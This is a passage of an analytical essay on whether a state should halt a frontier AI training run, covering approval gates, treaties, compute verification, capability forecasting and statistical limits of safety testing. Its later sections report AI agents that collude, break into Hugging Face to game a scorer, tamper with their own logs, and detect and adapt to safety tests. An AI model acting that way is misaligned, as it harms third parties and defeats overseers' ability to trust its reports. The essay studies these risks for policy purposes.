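The example run reaches its halfway gate with an estimated risk of 2%. If the government has set the limit at 1%, the run stops, just as it would under a 1% ceiling. The programme can resume the run once it shows that the risk of finishing is no more than 1%, which may take less than six months.

Suppose that safety work halves the risk every three months, which would produce the example's 0.5% after six. The programme could then resume after three months, at 1%. If the rival's chance of finishing first rises steadily, it would be 12.5% by then, and the total risk would be:

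0.125 × 4% + 0.875 × 1% = 1.375%

That total is the same as for the full six-month pause, and the chance of losing the lead is half as large. But the calculation is generous, because it assumes the developers can prove each improvement as soon as they make it.

The programme might pass the gate sooner if the model was sound all along. Suppose again that the 2% risk combines a 90% chance that the model is sound with a 10% chance that it has a hidden flaw carrying a 20% risk. The programme spends a month on tests that wrongly flag one sound model in ten. If the model passes, the remaining risk depends on what share of flawed models the tests would catch.

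| Flawed models that the tests catch | Risk after a clean result | Decision with a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.12% | Continue |
| 80% | 0.48% | Continue |
| 50% | 1.16% | Stay stopped |
| 20% | 1.80% | Stay stopped |

With tests that catch 80% of flawed models, the programme would get a clean result 83% of the time and could then continue after one month at about the same risk as after the six-month pause. In the other 17% of cases, the estimated risk would rise to 9.4%, which would be strong grounds to repair or drop the model. The tests have to catch at least 57% of flawed models for a clean result to bring the risk down to 1%, and it is uncertain whether any existing tests do.

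After a clean result, the run may continue only through the next step. If seven gates remain, there are eight steps left, and reviewers have to divide the 1% limit among them, as a government would divide a total ceiling among several runs.

If there is never enough evidence of control, the run never finishes, and staged approval does no more than a ceiling would to stop the rival from going ahead.

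### Would the gates survive a deadline?

Critics expect gates to become formalities once a deadline approaches, because reviewers will know what their superiors want and the team will present thin evidence as good enough. The launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 illustrates the risk. The night before, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching in the cold. NASA officials challenged the advice, and the company's managers withdrew it. The engineers later complained that they were made to prove the launch unsafe, when the usual practice was to prove it safe. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

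NASA had a review, but the burden of proof shifted under pressure. Hastings-Woodhouse expects similar pressure in an AI project, where officials who fear a rival may tolerate some risk of catastrophe if the tests are inconclusive. A single government project would avoid competition between companies and could apply one set of limits to all its work, but it would still face the foreign rival.

Supporters can point to a case in which safety concerns led a company to delay a release. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference and a White House meeting on AI. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but its tendency to take unauthorised actions meant that it "didn't quite meet the bar", in the words of the company's head of safety systems. However,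 OpenAI already had the model whose release it delayed, whereas a government that stops a training run doesn't yet have a finished one.

The better reply is that the details of the procedure affect how easily officials can get round it. If the run stops by default, someone has to approve continuing it and take responsibility for that decision. If approval requires a supermajority of the board, a minority can block it. The government could also rule that any relaxation of the standard applies only to later runs, so that nobody can lower it to rescue the current one. A determined leader might override all of this, but would have to do so openly within the government.

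### Danger between gates

A model could also become dangerous after it passes one gate and before it reaches the next. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an early forum post, notes that the ability to learn from examples in a prompt emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computing power. The post argues that the risk could therefore change within a threefold increase, and that OpenAI's more frequent tests are better than Anthropic's for this reason. Tests can also miss a problem that is already there, as OpenAI found in July when its staff began to use a model trained for long tasks.

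More frequent gates would help, but they take time. A week-long review at each of the seven gates in the second half of the example run would add seven weeks and raise the rival's chance of finishing first to nearly 7%. The team could save that time by training during the reviews, but the model would keep changing while the reviewers examined an old copy.

So containment also has to stay in place throughout the run, and staff need the power to stop the run without waiting for a gate. Even these measures assume that people have time to react. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions the speculative possibility that an AI system could improve itself to far beyond human ability within hours or even minutes. On 20 September, OpenAI took more than two and a half hours to stop a much less dangerous model.

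The reviewers therefore have to judge the model that the next step could produce, as well as the current one. Good behaviour at the last checkpoint isn't enough if another 10% of training might enable the model to escape. The run should resume only if the developers can show that their containment would hold against that stronger model, or that the step is too small to produce it.

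## Fifth position: no run without mutual restraint

Gates on a state's own run don't restrain its rival, so the fifth rule forbids the state to finish that run until the rival has accepted restraints too. Supporters of this rule see the race as the main danger, because it pushes both sides to cut safety work and could drive the loser to start a war. They disagree about how to get restraint. Some think self-interest is enough once both governments understand the risks. Others want a treaty with inspectors. Still others expect each side to hold back for fear that the other would otherwise sabotage its data centres.

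### The Manhattan Trap

A strong argument for refusing to race begins with beliefs that supporters of racing already hold. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two of them for the sake of argument. The first is that superintelligence would give whoever built it a decisive advantage, meaning military superiority so large that no rival could resist or catch up. The second is that governments know this and act rationally to protect their own survival.

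They add that the advantage would be decisive only if AI's military power jumped suddenly, since rivals could keep pace with gradual progress, and only if it could defeat a nuclear deterrent. From there they derive three dangers:

- **War.** A nuclear power that expects to be permanently at another state's mercy has good reason to attack first, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories. This step needs both beliefs, because the prize must be decisive and the rival must know it.
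- **Loss of control.** This step rests on the decisive advantage. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would be just as dangerous to its owner if it escaped control. A sudden jump in ability would also leave little time to develop controls, and a race would leave even less.
- **Concentrated power.** This also rests on the decisive advantage, but at home. The few people in charge of such a system could overpower their own country's institutions, so the United States might win the race and lose its democracy.

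Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a state could escape the danger of war and find none convincing. The rival might not realise what was at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing. The project might stay secret, but its enormous data centres would be hard to hide, and Soviet spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project. Or the rival might hold back because it expected to win, but that would mean the race was so close that nobody had time for safety work.

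They conclude that the two states face a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each would prefer mutual restraint to a race, and would race only if it expected the other to.

Katzke and Futerman's argument supports refusing to race only if the other side refuses too. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which Washington considers as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state concerned with its own survival would then build it.

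The argument is most effective against people like Aschenbrenner, who already hold both beliefs. It has less force against an official who only wants a better cyber weapon and expects the rival to have one a year later, because a rival has much less reason to start a war over that. But the official also has a much weaker reason to accept a 2% risk of permanent catastrophe.

### An agreement to halt

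The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, has written the most detailed plans for a treaty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) separates the ability to stop from the decision to stop. The ability is an "Off Switch", the technology, laws and institutions that governments would need to halt dangerous AI work everywhere. The decision is a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium that might last decades. A government that doubts the danger could still want the Off Switch as a precaution.

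*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft of such a treaty, which limits training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use.

| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer reports its code and data in advance, uses only approved techniques, and needs written consent from US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
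| Over 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from authorised exceptions such as medical technology |

These limits are low enough that the treaty would have banned DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Neither side could finish a run like the one in the example under these limits.

To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. The draft would require anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of their rated speed, they would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so someone who cheated while staying below the chip threshold would make slow progress.

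Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, informants and short-notice inspections. New chips would be easier to track, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors and another, ASML, makes all the most advanced machines for printing them. Inspectors would have constant physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant ways to check remotely what they were doing.

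The treaty would also restrict research, which is probably its most controversial part. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a run of 10²² operations could match what takes 10²⁴ today in a little over four years, and inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research, few enough to check through interviews and whistleblowers.

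The United States and China would run the treaty together, and each could veto decisions by the treaty's technical staff. Other countries would also have to comply. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the US and China both paused, it might take a couple of years for someone else to catch up.

They admit that the plan would give up America's lead, expose some secrets to inspectors and create powers that a government could abuse, and that there isn't the political will for it. But they think waiting would make the job harder, because once a model is dangerous to run, governments have to control its use as well as its training. OpenAI's Astra may already be past that point for cyberattacks.

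### Could a state hide a run?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for agreements like this, most of which concentrate on monitoring known chips. The paper describes this as feasible, because inspectors can cut the power as a last resort, but finding undeclared chips is harder.

Larger training sites are easier to detect. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers stand out in satellite images because buildings that small rarely have them. A site a tenth that size has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container.

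Those estimates assume nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state does try, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. Of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the data they used, researchers had traced 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the rest, but about a million would remain untraced.

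This is a serious problem for a treaty with MIRI's limits. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would pass 10²⁴ operations in about three days. A treaty that stopped only the largest runs would be much easier to enforce, because those runs need far more chips than anyone could easily hide. But it would allow more dangerous models, and its limit would also have to fall as algorithms improved.

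Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, since the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single piece of open research. A secret project also needs staff, any of whom might reveal it. Katzke and Futerman add that detection needn't be perfect. A state that badly wants to avoid a race will keep to an agreement if it is confident enough that the other side is doing so, and the worse the race would be, the less confidence it needs.

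Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspection thorough enough to prove compliance often exposes military secrets as well. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the largest training clusters apart from the computers that run military AI. That would help with a civilian lab, but a national weapons programme would be trying to build the military secret in the same building that inspectors needed to enter.

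### Restraint by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect restraint without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state has a reason to stop a rival's bid for AI dominance because the bid puts its own survival at risk. The rival could lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else.

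A rival state could begin with spying and covert sabotage of the training run, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. Every state knows that its rivals could do this, so none makes a bid for AI dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They believe it already describes the position of the major AI powers, because large AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

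To keep the threat from leading to war, they want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside. They would combine deterrence with efforts to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and continued competition in chips and weapons. A state could therefore go on building military AI, as long as its rivals didn't see this as a bid for dominance.

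In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, who studies deterrence at RAND, doubts that the threat would work. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about the rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked might also be able to prevent the attack.

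Mazarr's most serious objection is that nobody knows when to strike. Superintelligence will probably emerge through many small steps, with no obvious line for a rival to cross. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, and they expect the two sides to disagree about who is ahead. Each side would watch the other for signs of a breakthrough and might attack because of a false alarm. Mazarr also thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards. Nuclear deterrence kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on both being ready to do so.

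Barnett and Scher point out that MAIM also requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep out terrorists but open enough for a rival state to watch and sabotage. A programme that protected its model properly would weaken the deterrence. A cyberattack might also damage a half-trained model's safeguards without stopping the run, which could make loss of control more likely.

Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would improve its intelligence on AI projects abroad and keep investing in AI so that it didn't fall decisively behind. Above all, it would prepare to survive an attack or accident by dispersing and protecting its data centres, strengthening cybersecurity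 and practising disaster recovery.

This seems safer than threatening to bomb data centres, but it restrains attacks on AI projects and not the projects themselves. Under Mazarr's plan, a government could finish the example run now. The plan also depends on his view that superintelligence will arrive gradually. If it came suddenly, states would be under enormous pressure to break a promise not to attack, and cybersecurity would do little about a system that nobody could control. If both states hid and dispersed their data centres, as he suggests, inspectors would find it much harder to verify a halt.

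### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States and the Soviet Union once suspended nuclear weapons testing without a treaty and without trusting each other. *Atmospheric Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Fehner and Gosling, 2006), an official history for the US Department of Energy, describes how this happened.

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just completed a large series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing and asked the United States and Britain to do the same. President Eisenhower didn't follow at once, because an American series was about to begin. Experts from both sides met in Geneva in July and designed a network to detect secret tests, with up to 170 land stations and perhaps ten ships. Western experts believed it could detect most explosions above one kiloton. On 22 August Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October, and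 to extend the halt if the two sides set up effective inspections and made progress on arms control.

Both sides rushed to test before the deadline. The United States carried out 37 tests in Nevada in about fifty days, 18 of them safety experiments. The Soviet Union continued past the deadline, testing on 1 and 3 November. An AI agreement with a starting date would give developers a similar reason to hurry, and they would probably rush their safety checks first.

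Nobody built the Geneva network. Data from the autumn tests showed that it wouldn't have been good enough, and the Soviet Union demanded a veto over inspections, which its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, considered a cover for spying. Each side therefore had to monitor the other by its own means. The two sides also hadn't agreed on exactly what counted as a test. In early 1960, Los Alamos began 35 experiments with very small nuclear yields after Eisenhower decided that they weren't weapons tests. AI developers could likewise argue about whether an experiment counts as a training run.

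At the end of 1959 Eisenhower let the formal commitment expire, but promised not to resume testing without notice. The pause continued for another twenty months. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would test again, and it did so two days later. It set off fifty explosions in the atmosphere in sixty days, with a greater total yield than all earlier tests by all countries combined. It could hardly have organised that in two days, so it must have been preparing during the Geneva talks.

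The United States seems to have lost little of its ability to test during the pause. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, had tried to stay ready to resume full testing within 90 days. Its contractors kept digging tunnels, and its radiation and weather teams stayed in place. The United States resumed testing on 15 September, two weeks after the Soviet Union did.

But that test yielded only 2.6 kilotons, and Fehner and Gosling call the early American response "relatively puny". President Kennedy didn't approve a large series in the Pacific until March 1962. The delay was partly political, since he had first promised to test only underground, without fallout. Fehner and Gosling don't estimate how much progress in weapons design the United States gave up. In August 1958, Edward Teller had told Eisenhower that the latest tests had improved American weapons by a factor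 of two to five, and that another year or two of testing could bring similar gains. Teller was trying to prevent the moratorium, so his estimate is probably too high.

This history partly supports both sides of the argument about AI. Two hostile states stopped testing for almost three years with no inspectors. One of them then secretly prepared to resume, which gave it a head start. This did limited harm because the United States already had a large nuclear arsenal and could start testing again within weeks. A programme that paused the example run could likewise keep its checkpoint, chips and staff ready. However, a large nuclear test is hard to miss, while a state might finish a secret training run before anyone noticed. If finishing first gave that state a decisive advantage, its rival's readiness to resume would no longer help.

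In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. They left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad, and the United States carried out 713 more tests in Nevada by 1992. This suggests that an AI agreement should start by covering the largest data centres, which satellites can see, though developers might respond by moving their work to smaller ones.

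### The example run under an agreement

If the programme gives up the example run alone, the rival's 4% risk remains. Suppose instead that both sides agree to halt. Let *h* be the probability that the agreement holds. If it holds, nobody finishes and there is no risk from either run. If it fails, the rival finishes at 4%. The total risk is:

(1 − *h*) × 4%

This is less than the 2% risk of finishing now if *h* is above 50%, and less than the 1.375% risk of a six-month pause if *h* is above about 66%.

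| Choice | Total risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Give up alone, and the rival finishes | 4% |
| Finish now | 2% |
| Pause six months alone, then finish | 1.375% |
| Agreement with a 50% chance of holding | 2% |
| Agreement with an 80% chance of holding | 0.8% |
| Agreement with a 90% chance of holding | 0.4% |

The thresholds rise a little if the state also counts the harm of losing the lead. If it considers a catastrophe 30 times as bad as losing the lead, the agreement must have about a 67% chance of holding to be better than finishing the run now, and about a 69% chance to be better than the pause.

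Inspections can make a failed agreement less dangerous, and so lower the thresholds, even when they don't prevent cheating. Suppose inspectors would catch half of all breaches early enough for the programme to resume and finish first, at its original 2% risk. A failed agreement would then carry an average risk of 3%. The agreement would be safer than finishing now if its chance of holding were more than one in three, and safer than the pause if that chance were above about 54%.

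The state could also propose a shorter deal, under which both sides pause for six months and may then continue. If the rival kept to it, the programme could finish afterwards at a risk of 0.5%. If the rival cheated, the programme would be no worse off than if it had paused alone. On these numbers, the state should make the offer. But the rival would have little reason to accept a deal that let the programme finish first, so it would probably demand a longer halt or a share of the benefits.

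### Would the rival cheat?

The calculation doesn't show how large *h* is likely to be. Aschenbrenner's worry about secret cheating implies that *h* would be very low. Katzke and Futerman reply that a rational state wouldn't want a decisive advantage if getting it meant war or losing control, so it would cheat only if it expected the other side to cheat.

Their reply works only if the state thinks the dangers are large enough. In the example run, a rival that cheated without being caught would have a 60% chance of major weapons capability and a 4% risk of catastrophe. Cheating would be worth it if the rival considered the catastrophe less than 15 times as bad as the capability was good. A government that believed its own system was nearly safe would be tempted even if it considered catastrophe much worse than that. An agreement therefore needs each side to believe that its own run is dangerous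 as well as the other's, which is a good reason to share evidence of accidents.

The United States and China have begun to talk about this. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). At Shenzhen in November, the two presidents agreed that humans must remain involved in major military decisions made with AI, though Udinmwen noted that neither side had explained how this would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

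None of these commitments limits a training run. A state whose run suddenly failed could still use the incident channel to ask whether the other side had sabotaged it before deciding whether to retaliate. The channel could also give each government some of the evidence about accidents that a halt would depend on. But under a strict version of the fifth rule, the example run would have to stay stopped for now, and nothing would prevent the rival from finishing its own.

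## Can the risk and the capability be forecast well enough?

For a real run, forecasters would have to estimate what the finished model could do and how likely people would be to lose control of it. In the example run, both numbers were given. Even a rule that ignores military value needs the capability estimate, because a more capable model can do more damage if it escapes. Forecasters have much better evidence about capability than about control, but the evidence about capability is still weaker than the smooth curves on a developer's chart suggest.

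### Predicting a large run from small ones

During pretraining, developers track the model's "loss", a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Loss falls in a regular way as computing power grows, and a common formula for it is:

L = E + A ÷ C^α

Here L is the loss, C is the computing power, and E is the part of the loss that more computing power can't remove. A sets the size of the removable part, and α sets how quickly it falls as computing power grows. The developers train a series of small models by the same method, fit E, A and α to the results, and put the large run's planned computing power into the formula to predict its loss. If α is 0.05, for example, ten times the computing power cuts the removable part of the loss by about 11%.

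Extrapolation can work very well. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth as much computing power. The example run is already halfway through, so the programme would have to extrapolate only by a factor of two in computing power.

But a defence ministry doesn't want a low loss. It wants to know whether the model can break into a well-protected network, and the link between loss and a skill like that is much looser. One reason is that long tasks need many things to go right. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model fails if it gets any of them wrong:

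| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Steady improvement on single steps can look like a sudden jump on the whole task. Forecasters who measured the steps could predict the jump, but for a new kind of weapon they may not know what the steps are. Some trends also reverse. On one test in OpenAI's GPT-4 report, models had been getting worse as they grew, until GPT-4 did very well.

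The formula also holds only while the training method stays the same. Better data or a long phase of reinforcement learning can change the results, and reinforcement learning doesn't improve every skill equally. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. It warned that progress in other skills might not have accelerated in the same way.

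So a programme might predict its final loss very closely and still have to guess at the military result. A figure like the example run's 60% chance of major weapons capability would come from a panel of experts, who would use the curve as only one part of their evidence.

### Faster progress and weaker tests

Outsiders usually track ability by testing finished models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a widely used measure, the "50% time horizon", as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR (2026). In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and found that public models could manage checkable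 tasks of up to 27 hours.

The time horizon grows a little over threefold in a year at the older rate and tenfold at the newer one. At the newer rate, a state that paused for six months would have to expect the best models elsewhere to handle tasks about three times as long by the end of the pause.

According to the full title of the November report, these abilities "are getting harder to measure". As models improve, testers need longer tasks and need to know how long people take to complete them. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. For the version of the test it used in January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

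These problems affect the level of the time horizons more than their trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. There is also some doubt about what a doubling means. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for a model than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

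Other critics think the measure makes models look more useful than they are. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the horizons that forecasters infer from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This gap is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon could replace a military planner for three days. It doesn't prove that METR measured its own tasks badly, because work inside a company is messier than a test and depends on much unwritten knowledge.

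METR also tried tasks that need more judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This matters for a weapons programme because success at hacking is easier to check, since a break-in either works or doesn't. The model's ability to attack may therefore improve faster than its ability to help people design tests of whether they can control it.

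Even good forecasters find it hard to know when they are wrong. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* discusses an earlier forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a low estimate of 15 hours and a high estimate of 40. A model with a horizon of roughly 12 hours then appeared so early that the forecast looked much too low. By November the longest horizon was 27 hours, so the forecast now looks rather good, although the comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks by then.

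A government would find a foreign run harder to forecast, because much of the best evidence is private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about what that evidence meant. A state assessing a rival's secret programme would not have METR's access or the rival's help.

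### What a clean test record can prove

Forecasting loss of control is harder because forecasters have no curve to extrapolate. The most direct evidence would come from giving the model many chances to misbehave and counting how often it does.

Suppose the model fails each trial with probability *p*. The chance that it passes *n* independent trials is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If testers see no failures, they can rule out any *p* that would have made that result less than 5% likely, which is the usual standard. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, so after *n* trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

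| Failure rate that testers want to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 2%, the example run's risk now | 150 |
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.5%, the example run's risk after a pause | 600 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| Three in a million, Compton's supposed limit | 1,000,000 |

If the model fails once, testers need about 474 trials instead of 300 to show that its failure rate is below 1%. If they fix the fault, they have to restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different model.

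A computer can easily run three hundred trials of a simple task, but the failure rate per task isn't the same as the risk from a run. A finished model might carry out millions of tasks, and one bad enough failure would be a catastrophe. To keep the total risk below 1% over a million tasks, the rate of such failures would have to be below about one in 100 million, and showing that would take 300 million trials without one. Testing the risk from a run directly would be even less practical, because the state would have to train hundreds of models and release each one to see what happened.

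Testers look for milder failures, such as a model ignoring an instruction to stop, and use them to estimate how likely catastrophes are. This is sensible, but the statistics don't cover the step from one to the other, because nobody knows how many mild failures there are for every catastrophe or whether the two have the same causes.

### When a model suspects a test

The 3/*n* formula also assumes that the model behaves in a test as it would in real use. OpenAI has found that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested and may then give the answers evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Small inconsistencies in a test's data or tools can reveal that it is a test. In December, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute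 (UK AISI), reported that several properties people rely on to oversee models are weakening.

If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the tests it doesn't recognise count as evidence. After 300 trials without a failure, testers can normally conclude that the failure rate is below 1%. If the model recognised 90% of those trials, only 30 would count, and testers could rule out only failure rates above about 10%. They also might not know which 30 trials the model didn't recognise.

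Test awareness could change the decision on the example run. If there is a 10% chance that the model has a hidden flaw carrying a 20% risk, and tests catch 80% of flawed models, a clean result reduces the risk to 0.48%. If test awareness lowers the catch rate to 40%, a clean result reduces the risk only to 1.4%. Under a 1% limit, the run would then have to stay stopped, although it could have continued at the higher catch rate.

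Tests can be more convincing when the model has access to real systems, but its failures can then do real harm. Agents in one of the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests took action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened internet access and added live monitoring (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Testing a military model against realistic targets would carry a similar danger.

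### The July 2026 break-in

The best public evidence of how frontier models behave when a test gets out of control comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spend six days on its premises, and they reported their findings in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

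OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep each one isolated. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had received impossible tasks because of a mistake in the test, so they looked for ways to cheat. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

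The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined it anyway, because they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers". More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the shared message board at that stage quickly took part. Some also tampered with the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found this in about 7% of the records they examined, always on a small scale. Whenever agents explained why, they said they wanted to fool the scorer, not a human.

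The most worrying finding for anyone using the 3/*n* formula is that the agents influenced one another. The formula assumes that trials are independent, but once the agents could communicate, hundreds of them failed together. A thousand failure-free tests of agents working alone wouldn't have revealed how they would behave as a group. A military programme would probably run many copies of its model at once, so it would need to test large groups too, and each group would count as only one trial.

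The agents in this incident recognised that they were being tested, and they behaved badly to get a good score. Test awareness may therefore lead a model to hide its faults or to reveal them, depending on what the test appears to reward.

It is hard to say how much the break-in should raise anyone's estimate of a permanent catastrophe. One approach is to ask how much more likely such an incident would be if current training methods tended to produce models with a dangerous hidden flaw. The example run's model has a 10% chance of having one. If the incident is three times as likely when the model's family is flawed, that chance rises to 25% and the run's risk rises from 2% to 5%. If it is only one and a half times as likely, the run's risk rises to about 2.9%. The investigation doesn't provide this ratio, and it didn't cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances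 or how their behaviour arose in training. There was also so much material that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the episode "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one. There had been smaller ones before it. In May, according to The Decoder, METR had published a report documenting 44 incidents in which AI agents at four companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of tasks those agents carried out.

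### When the calculation itself is wrong

Suppose that a programme produces a careful safety argument and concludes that the risk is one in a million. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that this number is the risk only if the argument is sound. The theory behind it could be false, the model could leave something out, or someone could have made a mistake in the arithmetic. The full risk is:

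P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

If one argument of this kind in a thousand has a serious flaw, and the risk is 1% when it does, the second part of the formula comes to one in 100,000, ten times the risk that the programme calculated. Doing the sums more precisely wouldn't help, because nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is seriously flawed.

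The effect is strongest when the calculated risk is tiny, because the true risk can then be much further above that figure than below it, but it still matters for larger risks. If the programme calculates a risk of 0.5% after the pause, but there is a 20% chance that its method is flawed and the risk is really 5%, the overall risk is 1.4%. That would breach a 1% ceiling that the run appeared to meet comfortably.

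The Castle Bravo test shows that excellent scientists can base a forecast on a false assumption. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, and at most 8. The bomb produced 15, mainly because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. Even doubling the expected yield to be safe would have left the estimate too low. Fallout contaminated all 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat. It also drifted over inhabited islands, and servicemen didn't evacuate the people of Rongelap until two days later.

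The other tests of the series at Bikini went wrong too, and not always in the same direction.

| Test, 1954 | Predicted yield (megatons) | Actual yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 4 to 8 | 15 |
| Romeo | 4 | 11 |
| Koon | 1 | 0.11 |
| Union | 3 to 4 | 6.9 |
| Yankee II | 8 | 13.5 |

These physicists had well-tested equations and nearly a decade of earlier explosions to learn from. Physicists in the same weapons programme had correctly calculated that the atmosphere wouldn't ignite, but being right on one question didn't guarantee being right on another. AI developers have no such well-tested equations, so the chance that their safety argument contains a serious flaw must be higher than one in a thousand.

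A programme can reduce the danger by using several arguments that don't share assumptions. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1%. In practice, they are unlikely to be fully independent. For example, an argument that the model has no bad aims and an argument that monitors would catch it misbehaving might both depend on its written reasoning being honest.

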